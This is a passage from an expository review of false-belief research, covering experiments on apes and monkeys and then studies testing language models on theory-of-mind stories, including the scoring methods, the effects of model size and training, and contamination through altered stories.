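Dennett meant his banana test for chimpanzees. From 1999, researchers gave apes several such tests, in which the ape could get food by working out what someone else wrongly believed. The apes showed no reliable sign of doing so.

*Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2019) describes one of these tests, which Kaminski, Call and Tomasello published in 2008. Two chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide good food in one of three buckets. The experimenter then blocked one chimpanzee's view and handled the food while the other watched. The chimpanzee who had missed this chose a bucket first, out of the other's sight. The chimpanzee who had seen it could then choose a bucket or take a guaranteed but worse piece of food. Choosing a bucket made sense only if the first chimpanzee had picked the wrong one.

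When the experimenter had moved the food to a different bucket, the chimpanzees gambled more often than in control trials. Gambling was the right choice, but they could have made it by thinking only that the rival did not know where the food was. In another version, the experimenter lifted the food and put it back in the same bucket. The rival was still right about where it was, yet the chimpanzees again gambled more often than in the control trials. An animal that tracked the rival's belief should have played safe.

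Other tests gave similar results. In a 2001 experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, chimpanzees did not distinguish between a rival who had no information about the food and one who was misinformed. In two further tests, apes scored below chance, as three-year-old children do. Horschler and colleagues suspect these apes were following misleading cues. In one test a helpful person had marked a container, and in the other a rival was straining to reach one.

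### King Kong and the haystacks

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues recorded where apes looked instead of giving them a food choice. They kept the design of Southgate's film for toddlers but replaced its plot with a quarrel between a man and an ape-like character called King Kong. In one film, King Kong hides from the man in one of two haystacks. In another, he steals a stone from the man and hides it in one of two boxes.

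As in Southgate's film, the man first searched correctly in two practice scenes, once on each side. In the test, he saw where King Kong or the stone was first hidden. King Kong or the stone then moved to the second hiding place, either while the man was watching or after he had left, and in both versions was gone from the scene before he came back. The man then approached a point midway between the two places, and the film stopped before he searched either.

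| Film | When the move happened | Looked first where the man should think it is | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | While he watched | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Haystacks | While he was away | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Boxes | While he watched | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Boxes | While he was away | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Forty apes watched the haystack film: 19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and seven orangutans. Of the 30 that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have expected King Kong. Apes looking at random would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten (P = 0.098), so this result is weak by itself. The result from the box film was clearer. Thirty apes watched it, 22 looked at a box, and 17 of those looked first at the one that matched the actor's false belief (P = 0.016). Twenty-nine apes saw both films, and their combined first looks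 favored the places that matched the actor's false beliefs more strongly than would be likely by chance (P = 0.001).

As with the toddlers, an ape could not succeed in both versions by looking at the first or last hiding place, or by expecting a man who didn't know where the object was to search in the wrong place. The eye tracker also showed that the apes had followed the object's moves. This counts against an explanation Heyes offered for the toddlers' looks, in which the viewer misses the move and imagines the object in its old place.

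In 2017 Krupenye and others ran a version of the test with inanimate objects, the control that Heyes had asked for in infant studies, and concluded that general effects of attention and memory could not explain where the apes looked. But the same researchers have since said that apes do not reliably anticipate actions without a lively social scene, so the apes may have done badly with the objects because they were bored.

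### Helping with the wrong box

In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) tested whether apes would act on another's false belief as well as anticipate what it would lead him to do. They first taught 34 apes to unlock two boxes. A man then put an object in one box and left, and an assistant moved it to the other box and locked both. The man came back either in time to watch the move or only afterwards. In both cases he then tugged at the empty box without opening it and pushed both boxes towards the ape.

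If the man did not see the object being moved, he is presumably tugging at the empty box because he wants the object, so an ape can help him by unlocking the other box. If he saw the move, he must want the empty box open for some other reason. Apes unlocked the box with the object in 76.5 per cent of trials when he had not seen the move and 53.1 per cent when he had. They got a grape whichever box they chose, so they did not have to compete for food or resist grabbing it. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that this may be why the apes did better than in the older tests.

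An ape might also have reasoned that anyone who does not know where his object is must be looking for it. The researchers tested this in a second study with 29 of the apes. In one condition, the man last saw the object in the assistant's hand, so he had no belief about which box it was in. The apes chose the box with the object 50.1 per cent of the time in this condition, compared with 72 per cent when he had a false belief.

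The result is hard to interpret because the apes chose between the boxes at random when the man knew where the object was, although they should have helped him with the empty one. Buttelmann and colleagues think that apes may not understand why anyone would want to open an empty box, and note that 16-month-old children behaved in the same way. That is plausible, but the apes still gave a clearly correct response only when the man was mistaken. The study is also not fully independent of the King Kong films, since 20 of the 34 apes took part in both studies.

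### A rule that predicts the same looks

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had proposed a simpler explanation for such results in 2005, in response to Onishi and Baillargeon's work with infants. The subject may be following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. This is a behaviour rule, because it links a situation to an action without reference to what the person thinks. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had raised a similar objection to chimpanzee research in 2003.

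An ape that attributes a belief to the man and an ape that uses the rule would reason like this:

- **With a belief:** he saw the stone go into the left-hand box, so he thinks it is there, so he will reach for that box.
- **With the rule:** he saw the stone go into the left-hand box, so he will reach for that box.

An ape could predict where a man will search either by attributing a false belief to him or by following a rule about behaviour. Nobody can observe a belief, so an ape that attributes one has to infer it from events such as what the man saw. The rule can start from the same events and give the same prediction, whatever events a new transfer task uses to create the false belief. Testing more apes or using different hiding places would make it more certain that apes make this prediction, but would not show why they make it.

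The rule also fits the helping task. When the man didn't see his object being moved, he tugged at the box where he had last seen it, so an ape could conclude that he wanted the object. In the second study's ignorance condition, he had last seen it in the assistant's hand, so an ape could not use the rule to work out what he wanted. Experimenters can test whether children use the rule or reason about belief by having a friend tell Sally where the marble is, but that requires language.

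Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that every transfer task is open to this objection. They reply that their apes had never seen a man search haystacks for someone in a King Kong costume, and so could not have learned what happens next. This counts against a rule about particular cues, but the proposed rule, that agents search where they last saw something, is more general. Andrews (2005) reports that the psychologist Josep Call similarly distinguishes apes that respond to cues from apes that build abstract categories of behaviour. An ape with the category "searching where one last saw something" could apply it to haystacks the first time it saw them.

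They also argue that one rule cannot easily explain all the evidence about what apes understand of others' goals, sight and knowledge. This is a fair point about theory of mind in general, but the evidence only indirectly supports the claim about belief, because an ape may understand what others see and want without understanding that they can be mistaken.

### Seeing through a barrier

In 1998 Heyes proposed a way round the problem, known as the goggles test. The subject learns from its own experience whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, such as a pair of goggles, and then watches someone else wear the goggles. One group has worn goggles that block the view, and another has worn goggles that look the same but are see-through. Both groups watch the same person do the same things, so if they expect different actions, the difference can't come from that person's behaviour.

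Atsushi Senju and colleagues used this method with 18-month-olds in 2011. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore a trick blindfold that they could see through. All then watched a film in which a woman saw a puppet hide an object. She put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the object away. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, but not those who had worn the trick one, looked to where she had last seen the object, as if they thought she did not know it was gone.

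Chimpanzees had mixed results on earlier versions of the test. They did not beg more from a person, or follow the person's gaze more, when the person's mask was see-through than when it was opaque. But when competing for food, they tried to steal it from behind a screen they knew to be opaque rather than one they knew to be see-through.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined the method with the King Kong film. They tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans). An experimenter showed each ape a cloth barrier on wheels and moved food and other objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes. For the other 24, it was a mesh that looked the same as the opaque cloth from a distance but was see-through up close.

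On a later day, the apes watched King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes while the man looked on. The man then went behind the barrier, and King Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. An ape that had found the barrier opaque should expect the man to return to the box where he last saw the object. An ape that had seen through it should think the man knows the object is gone, and have no reason to expect him to choose either box.

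The groups differed in how long they looked at each box during the man's six-second reach (P = 0.033), but not in where they looked first (P = 0.46). Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting its looking time at the second box from its looking time at the first, then dividing by the total. An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score 0.5. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the box where the man had last seen the object, while the others had no clear preference. This analysis covers only 30 apes, because the other 17 looked at neither box.

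#### What the two measures imply

An ape's first look seems a more natural sign of what it expects than its total looking time, and first looks were the main evidence in 2016. Kano and colleagues reply that measuring total looking time gives the ape longer to form an expectation and is less affected by a stray glance. They add that this measure has given more consistent results in studies of people, and that apes also looked longer at the correct box in the earlier film.

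This makes total looking time a reasonable measure, but using two measures makes a positive result by chance more likely. If barriers had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 10 per cent of the time. A simple correction halves the threshold to 0.025, and the observed p-value of 0.033 does not meet it. This correction is somewhat too strict because the measures are not independent. Even so, the experiment gives only moderate support for a difference between the groups, and finding no difference in first looks does not establish that the groups did not differ.

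The task was also quite demanding for the apes, who had to recognise the barrier, remember what it was like, apply that to the man and work out what he had missed. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* tested whether adult humans do this spontaneously, and found that a blindfolded person's belief had no detectable influence on the adults' responses. Failing this kind of test is therefore poor evidence that a subject cannot attribute beliefs.

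#### A subtler rule

Even if the difference between the groups is real, some philosophers think that an ape could pass without attributing any mental state. In their view, an ape that looks at the opaque cloth may learn only that the cloth blocks a straight line between eyes and objects. It could then apply a longer rule, that people search in the last place to which they had an unblocked line of sight.

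*Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* offers a related explanation, that an animal with plenty of experience of opaque barriers may have learned that others do not interact with objects behind them. To avoid this problem, the researchers built two telescopes for human participants. Both had transparent lenses, but one made an object at a particular distance invisible, so whether someone could see the object did not depend on a solid barrier. Kano and colleagues cite different evidence against the line-of-sight rule, a 2018 experiment in which Robert Lurz and others used mirrors to separate what a person could see from the direction of that person's gaze.

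However, an ape might understand that the man could not see through the cloth and expect him to search where he last saw the object, without attributing a belief to him. The goggles test was designed to show whether animals understand seeing, so it does not rule out this explanation. Michael Tomasello, who helped run both the 2016 films and the helping task, argued in 2018 that the apes' success requires them only to track what someone has seen.

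Kano and colleagues suggest testing whether apes can recognize when someone is mistaken about what an object is, as when a person does not know that a pen is also a rattle. Apes could not pass such a test just by knowing where the person last saw the object. Kano and colleagues also note that scrub jays and ravens use their own experience of seeing and stealing to protect their hidden food from thieves. This is good evidence that some birds take account of what a rival can see or might do, but it does not show that they understand false belief.

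### Monkeys that expect nothing

Horschler and colleagues doubt that primates represent even another animal's ignorance. They tested Alia Martin and Laurie Santos's 2016 proposal that primates form "awareness relations", which link someone to information that the observer takes to be true, such as where some fruit is. The link is either on or off. If the fruit moves while the other person cannot see it, the link switches off and the observer has no expectation about where that person will search, even if the fruit goes straight back to where it was.

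That would explain why the chimpanzees in the food-choice test reacted the same way whether the experimenter moved the food or put it back. To test the idea directly, Horschler and colleagues showed free-ranging rhesus macaques a man who watched a plastic fruit go into one of two boxes. A screen then blocked his view. Either the fruit came out of its box and went back in, or the box opened and closed while the fruit stayed still. The man then reached into one of the boxes, and the researchers timed how long the monkeys looked.

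| Experiment | What moved while he could not see | Looking time when he reached into the wrong box | Looking time when he reached into the right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (144 monkeys) | The fruit | 3.54 seconds | 3.64 seconds |
| 1 (144 monkeys) | The box | 3.19 seconds | 2.32 seconds |
| 2 (199 monkeys) | The fruit | 3.63 seconds | 3.62 seconds |
| 2 (199 monkeys) | The box | 3.65 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

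The man knew where the fruit was in every case. Monkeys looked longer at his mistake if only the box had moved, but not if the fruit had moved. In the first experiment, the difference between these two patterns could easily have been due to chance. In the larger second experiment, it was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04).

These results are also hard to explain with the behaviour rule. The man last saw the fruit go into one box, so a monkey that followed the rule should have expected him to reach there whether or not the fruit had briefly come out. The chimpanzees in the food-choice test should likewise have expected their rival to find the food after the experimenter put it back. Anyone who uses the rule to explain where the apes looked must also explain why primates do not use it in these tests.

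Royka, Horschler and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, asked why monkeys look equally long at both boxes when a person has a false belief about which one holds the fruit. The monkeys might expect the person to reach into either box, or they might have no expectation at all. To find out, the researchers added a third box, behind a dividing wall, that never held the fruit. If the monkeys expected the person to choose one of the first two boxes, they should have been surprised when he reached into the third.

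They weren't, even when the man had seen that the extra box was empty. In a third study, he watched every move and so knew where the fruit was, and the monkeys looked longer when he reached into either wrong box. They could evidently follow the three-box scene, so confusion is unlikely to explain the earlier results. From the three studies, which tested 419 monkeys in all, Royka and colleagues conclude that monkeys discard what they had noted about a person's knowledge once that person misses a change.

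### Why gaze and surprise disagree

If apes do the same, it is hard to explain why they looked at the correct haystack and box. Royka and colleagues suggest that something may direct an ape's attention to the place without the ape making a prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, because apes that looked where the man last saw the object must have kept some record of what he had seen, at least in those films.

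Horschler, MacLean and Santos argued in 2020 that researchers should interpret the apes' gaze with caution, because similar gaze studies of humans have been hard to replicate. Kano, Call and Krupenye replied in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests* that the main result has held up across several groups and species of primate. They think the apes did well because the films showed a dramatic conflict with an obvious goal, while the monkeys watched fruit slide along a stage and were often distracted.

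Lively films may well matter, but distraction does not explain why animals watching the same sort of stage had clear expectations when the person knew where the fruit was. The 2016 and 2019 ape studies are also not fully independent, because much the same team ran both and most of the apes in the second had taken part in the first. The apes had not learned the answer from the earlier films, which stopped before the man searched, but a replication by a different team with new apes would be a much better check.

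In 2020 another team, Hayashi and colleagues, reported a similar result in macaque monkeys, which looked towards the place where a character with a false belief should search. Macaques therefore pass tests that record where they look before an action but fail tests that time how long they look after it. Kano, Call and Krupenye think the two methods mostly measure the same abilities. If so, one method is giving a misleading result, and nobody has yet shown which.

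### Pointing for someone who does not know

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested the awareness account in a different way. If apes cannot represent ignorance, they should not be able to act on it. Three male bonobos each watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A partner sat opposite, behind a barrier that either had a window or blocked his view. The barrier was then removed, and for ten seconds the partner looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If he found the food, the bonobo ate it.

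The three bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when their partner had not seen the food go under it. The odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high as when he had seen it. One bonobo, Nyota, also took part in a control test, and pointed much less when nobody was there to point for. The partner behaved the same way in both conditions while the bonobos decided whether to point, so they were not just responding to his hesitation. The experiment shows that these three bonobos took account of what their partner had seen, but it isn't a false-belief test, because the ignorant partner had no belief about which cup held the food.

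Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept the result but not the conclusion that apes represent ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. When a stranger walks by, the prisoner will bang on the window and point to the key without any idea of what the stranger knows. A bonobo might likewise point because it has no expectation about what its partner will do, and hold back only when it knows that he has seen the food. They say that evidence of representing ignorance would require showing that apes expect something particular of an ignorant person. An ape might expect him to look for information, for instance, or be surprised if he found food on his first try among fifty hiding places.

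Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, answer that the bonobos may already have expected that their partner probably would not find the food without help. They think this explanation best fits the other evidence that apes can track beliefs, but agree that their experiment cannot rule out the alternative. They also endorse the tests that Royka and Santos propose, and suggest that monkeys, apes and humans may differ in how much of another's mind they can represent.

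## Giving the task to language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It cannot watch Anne move the marble, so researchers describe the scene in writing and look at how the model continues the story or answers a question about it.

Some earlier AI systems watched agents act. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the moves of simple artificial agents in a grid. Some agents could see only the squares near them, so an object they were heading for could move without their noticing. ToMnet's predictions reflected this, changing less when the agent could not see the object move. The team had generated all the training data, so they knew exactly what ToMnet had encountered before the test, which researchers seldom know about a language model.

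### From a scene to a score

The simplest method is to ask the question and read the reply. This suits models trained to follow instructions, such as chatbots. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may continue the story instead of answering, so van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, gave base models unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". They still failed most of the theory-of-mind tests, while instruction-trained models from the GPT family often did better than children aged seven to ten.

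The second method needs no written reply. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the two hiding places. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, print a passage that shows how this works. David stores some wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back and wants to put the wine out. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researcher calculates the log odds of the two places:

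log odds = log₂ (probability of "garage" / probability of "fridge")

A positive number means that the model favours the garage, which is right if David was away. If he watched Marta move the wine, the right answer is the fridge and the number should be negative. Here are some invented figures for two models:

| Model and story | "Garage" | "Fridge" | Log odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, David is away | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | Right |
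| Model A, David watches | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 | Right |
| Model B, David is away | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 | Wrong |
| Model B, David watches | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 | Right |

Model B gets the false-belief story wrong, but its log odds are higher when David is away than when he watches, so what David saw makes some difference to its answer. Researchers call such a model sensitive to David's knowledge, even if it gets most false-belief stories wrong.

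Log odds can reveal a weak tendency that a written answer would hide. But they cover only the next word, so a model that would normally reason for several sentences before answering gets no chance to do so.

### Forty new tasks

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) started much of the debate about whether language models have a theory of mind. The final version was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024, and the models tested are now old.

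Kosinski assumed that the models had met the classic stories in training, and so used 40 new tasks, 20 with an unexpected transfer and 20 with unexpected contents. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. The model has to complete the sentence "John will look for the cat in the". It also has to complete a sentence about where the cat really is, which serves as a control question. Three further stories give John a true belief:

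- John is still there when Mark moves the cat.
- Mark phones John and tells him where the cat is now.
- Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

Kosinski also ran all four stories with the basket and the box exchanged. Each of the resulting eight stories had two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly.

This test is stricter than the one most children get. Its controls detect most of the shortcuts children could use, including assuming that anyone who was away will be wrong, which gives the wrong answer when the cat goes back in the basket. They do not detect use of the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it or last heard it was.

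ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and ChatGPT-4, from June 2023, solved 75 per cent. ChatGPT-4 did better on unexpected contents (90 per cent) than on unexpected transfer (60 per cent). GPT-3-davinci-003, from late 2022, solved 90 per cent of the tasks in Kosinski's first version. Its score fell to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20 per cent with the true-belief controls. The controls lowered ChatGPT-4's score less, from 95 to 75 per cent.

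Kosinski also fed ChatGPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. Before the story said where the cat was, the model assigned a 61 per cent probability to John looking in the box and 31 per cent to the basket. Once John had put the cat in the basket, the basket's probability rose to about 100 per cent and stayed there after Mark moved the cat. In 1,000 completions of the full story, John looked in the basket 99.4 per cent of the time and in the box 0.6 per cent.

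Kosinski says that ChatGPT-4 matched six-year-olds. The comparison is loose, because children in the pooled studies usually answered one question about belief rather than completing sixteen sentences. Even if the scores are compared directly, Wellman and colleagues' equation predicts ChatGPT-4's score of 75 per cent for children of about four years and eight months.

#### What Kosinski concluded and how others replied

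Kosinski considers three explanations. The models may have recalled the endings of similar stories, they may have used patterns in the wording, or they may have tracked what the characters believed. Kosinski thinks the first two probably account for some of the answers. But a memorised ending would be wrong for most of the controls, so a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt it. Kosinski suggests this ability may have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text, since text often describes people with different beliefs.

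In support, Kosinski points out that the 11 models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, as if both depended on a single ability. This is weak evidence, because the models ranged from a small one from 2018 to ChatGPT-4, and models that different would probably rank in much the same order on many language tests.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply in the same journal, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that it is premature to attribute theory of mind to these models. They argue that the sudden jump in scores makes it likely that developers trained or engineered the newer models to solve such tasks. Even if developers did not, a model might pass by recognising patterns in its training text and human feedback, both of which come from people who have a theory of mind. Pang and colleagues want tests whose structure differs radically from the published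 ones, and they want any case for theory of mind in models to rest on several kinds of evidence, as in research on animals.

The jump is a poor reason to suspect special training, because all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates small improvements. If a model's mistakes are independent, it needs to complete about 90 per cent of individual sentences correctly to solve 20 per cent of the tasks, and about 98 per cent to solve 75 per cent. Real mistakes tend to cluster, but a modest gain in accuracy could still produce a large jump in the number of tasks solved.

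Their point about patterns is harder to answer. Kosinski had argued that exposure to similar stories is unavoidable, and that children too seem to develop theory of mind by hearing about people with differing beliefs. Both sides therefore accept that the models learned from examples, but they disagree about whether what the models learned is general enough to count as tracking beliefs. New stories with the same structure as the old ones can't settle that disagreement.

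### Forty-one open models

Kosinski's strongest models belonged to a company that did not publish their training data. Sean Trott and others have since used the log-odds method on models that outsiders can examine more closely. They began with a single commercial model, GPT-3, in Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*

For that study they wrote 12 stories like the one about David's wine, each in 16 versions, making 192 passages. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence says "thinks" or describes an action, which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. Each passage mentions both places twice, and the order is balanced so that a model that always picks the first or the last place mentioned will be right only half the time. But nobody tells the character about the move in any passage, so a model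 that picks the place where the character last saw the object will get all 192 right.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. After correction for the number of tests, 14 models were sensitive to what the character knew, and all 14 shifted in the right direction.

| Who answered | Right answers |
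|---|---|
| People who passed the attention checks | 82.7% |
| Best of the 41 models | 74.5% |
| GPT-3, in the earlier study | 74.5% |
| All people who named one of the two places | 73.1% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The measured gap between people and the best models depends on which participants are included. Each of 1,156 online participants read one passage, completed its last sentence and then said where the object had been at the start and at the end. The researchers kept the 613 who met their criteria, and most of the others had got one of those two locations wrong. Many of those excluded were probably not paying attention, so the higher score, from the 613, is the better estimate of what attentive adults can do. But the 613 had shown that they followed the story, while the models' scores include passages in which the models may not have tracked the object's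 location.

The 41 models are small. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. Size mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but the amount of training text and further training in following instructions had no reliable effect. The researchers also tested seven larger open models, most with 70 billion parameters or slightly more. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, and the best got 73.4 per cent right.

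Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, so their figure of 74.5 per cent is weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) had already compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people and found that it performed at or above human level on false beliefs. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that models often match or beat people on story tasks, though simple changes to the stories can still make them fail. They tested models in games instead. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned a different number of steps ahead, and did better than the human players. This goes beyond completing a familiar kind of story, but no player has to hold a false belief.

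### The effect of the word "thinks"

If David watched Marta move the wine from the garage to the fridge, he knows where it is, so the answer should be "fridge" whether the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". But Trott and colleagues found that both people and models are more likely to answer "garage" when the passage uses "thinks".

The reason may be how people use the word "thinks". Someone who says "David knows the wine is in the fridge" accepts that it is there. Saying "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" doesn't commit the speaker either way, but a speaker who was sure would normally say "knows", so "thinks" suggests that David may be wrong. Rakoczy explains children's failures on true-belief controls in a similar way. A model could learn the connection between "thinks" and error from text alone.

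The word "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the object's starting place by about 2.8 for people and 2.9 for the median model. But what the character had seen influenced people's answers much more than any model's.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models on the same passages. Some are from the OLMo family, whose developers publish the training data, and the researchers found no copies of the passages in it. The next table uses their results to show how often each size of OLMo 2, at the end of its main training on text, chose the starting place (the garage in David's story). A model that tracked David's belief would choose the garage every time he was away and never when he had watched.

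| Parameters | "Goes to get", David was away | "Goes to get", David watched | "Thinks", David was away | "Thinks", David watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94 per cent on false-belief stories with "thinks". It also chose the starting place 81 per cent of the time when David had watched the move, so most of that score comes from a tendency to choose the starting place after "thinks". When the sentence described an action instead, the model's answers depended much more on what David had seen.

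Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. The larger OLMo models choose the starting place more often in general, which has this effect. They also distinguish better between stories where David is away and stories where he is watching. With "goes to get", the difference in how often they choose the starting place grows from 2 percentage points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest. Larger models therefore seem to have both a stronger bias toward the starting place and more sensitivity to what David saw.

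To see how the word "thinks" affects a model's answers, the researchers measured how one model's internal activity differed between passages containing the word and matching passages without it. They then added that difference to the model's activity while it processed an action sentence. The model got more false-belief stories right and more true-belief stories wrong, as if the passage had contained "thinks".

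Later training had mixed effects. Models trained to follow instructions made fewer mistakes on false-belief stories that ended with an action, which are the hardest for base models. Models trained to reason step by step did worse on both those stories and true-belief ones, perhaps partly because the method did not let them write out any reasoning.

### When the ability appears in training

The OLMo developers also publish copies of their models saved at different points in training, so researchers can follow a model's progress much as psychologists follow children's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80 per cent on a grammar test within the first 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. It needed at least 300 billion before it scored steadily above chance on the belief passages.

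Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2, trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens of text, with Pythia, an older family of models trained on about 300 billion. The Pythia models, even the one with 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance, and the smallest OLMo model did too, despite its larger training set. Only the OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. Doing better than chance evidently requires both enough parameters and enough training text.

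A subject that tracks David's belief should first be able to follow what happens to the wine. The researchers asked the 13-billion-parameter model where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. The model generally learned to answer these questions before the belief questions, and answered them better. This is the order one would expect if it used the facts to work out the belief.

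Other results from the same model fit this less well. When asked who had put the object in its original location, it tended to name the person who later moved it. The researchers also replaced David with Marta in the last sentence. Marta moved the wine to the fridge, so she knows where it is, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the" the model favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly if David had been away during the move, even though his absence has no bearing on what Marta believes.

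This error is more informative than a wrong answer about David would be. A model can answer correctly about David by responding to signs that somebody in the story is mistaken, without keeping track of who. Every passage in the standard set asks about the character who may have missed the move, so a model could get a perfect score using this shortcut.

### What the models reveal about children's learning

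Trott and colleagues began this work to test the language-exposure theory, which holds that children learn about belief partly by hearing people talk about it. Verbs such as "think" and "know" draw attention to states of mind, and a sentence like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" can be true even if Fred stayed at home. Conversation also shows children that other people know different things. The difficulties of deaf children who learn to sign late fit this theory, but those children also miss other kinds of social experience.

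A base language model learns only from text, without social experience. Several base models are sensitive to what a character knows, so text must contain enough information to produce that sensitivity without an inborn concept of belief. This supports the theory that children can learn about beliefs from language, although it does not show that children learn in the same way as the models.

A second question is whether patterns in text can fully account for how people respond to the task. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, reanalysed the GPT-3 study to predict what share of people would choose the starting place in each passage. GPT-3's log odds, together with simple features such as the order of the places, accounted for about 33 per cent of the variation between passages. Replacing the log odds with whether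 the character had seen the move raised this to 65.5 per cent, and using both gave 66 per cent. GPT-3's probabilities therefore captured only part of how people responded to what the character saw, and the same was true of all 41 open models.

Trott and his co-authors infer that people may draw on something besides language, such as social experience or an innate capacity. That is reasonable given these models' results, but the models may not be good enough. As they acknowledge, a single model that fully accounted for people's answers would show that text can be sufficient, while any number of failures leaves open the possibility that a better model would succeed. Even if current commercial systems got every passage right, their success would not show what text alone can teach, because their developers also train them on human judgements of their answers.

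The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had been trained on trillions of tokens by the time it scored above chance, far more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. Most children pass before they are six. Even if a larger text-only model matched adults, researchers would still have to explain how children pass with so much less language.

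## Altered stories and other tests for shortcuts

A four-year-old who takes the Sally test has usually never heard the story, so she cannot answer from memory. But a language model's training data almost certainly includes the story many times, in textbooks, research papers and articles that explain the answer. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains test items or close copies of them.

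### What a model can learn from the answers

In the simplest form of contamination, a model can repeat an answer that followed the same words in its training text. A researcher can prevent this by writing a new story, as Kosinski did with one about John and a cat. But a model trained on many such stories may have learned a template in which someone puts a thing in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the first person comes back and looks in the first place. The template still works when the names and objects are new. To detect it, the researcher needs an altered story, which is a standard story with a small edit that changes the right answer or the clues to it.

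| What the model has learned | Published Sally story | Same plot, new names and objects | Same plot, but Sally can see into both containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to that exact text | Right | No help | Wrong |
| The template | Right | Right | Wrong |
| How to work out what a character believes | Right | Right | Right |

For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, researchers wrote new false-belief stories with the same logic as the published ones, and the models still answered almost perfectly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports the objection that these models may have memorised the wording of published tests. The new stories largely answer that objection, but a model that had learned the plot these stories share would also have passed. Searching a model's training data for the test passages has the same limitation, because it finds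 copies of a story but misses the many other stories with the same plot.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports on training small models to answer false-belief questions by rewarding correct answers. The models improved on questions similar to their training questions, but their scores on other sets stayed flat or fell. Some were trained on false-belief questions from FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave. These models did no better than before on questions about the same conversations that asked for a list. If they had learned to keep track of who knew what, they should have improved on both kinds of question.

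### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) slightly changed stories from the first version of Kosinski's study. He gave them to GPT-3.5, the best-performing model in that version, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, so after reading the label she should believe it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave this answer a probability of 99 per cent.

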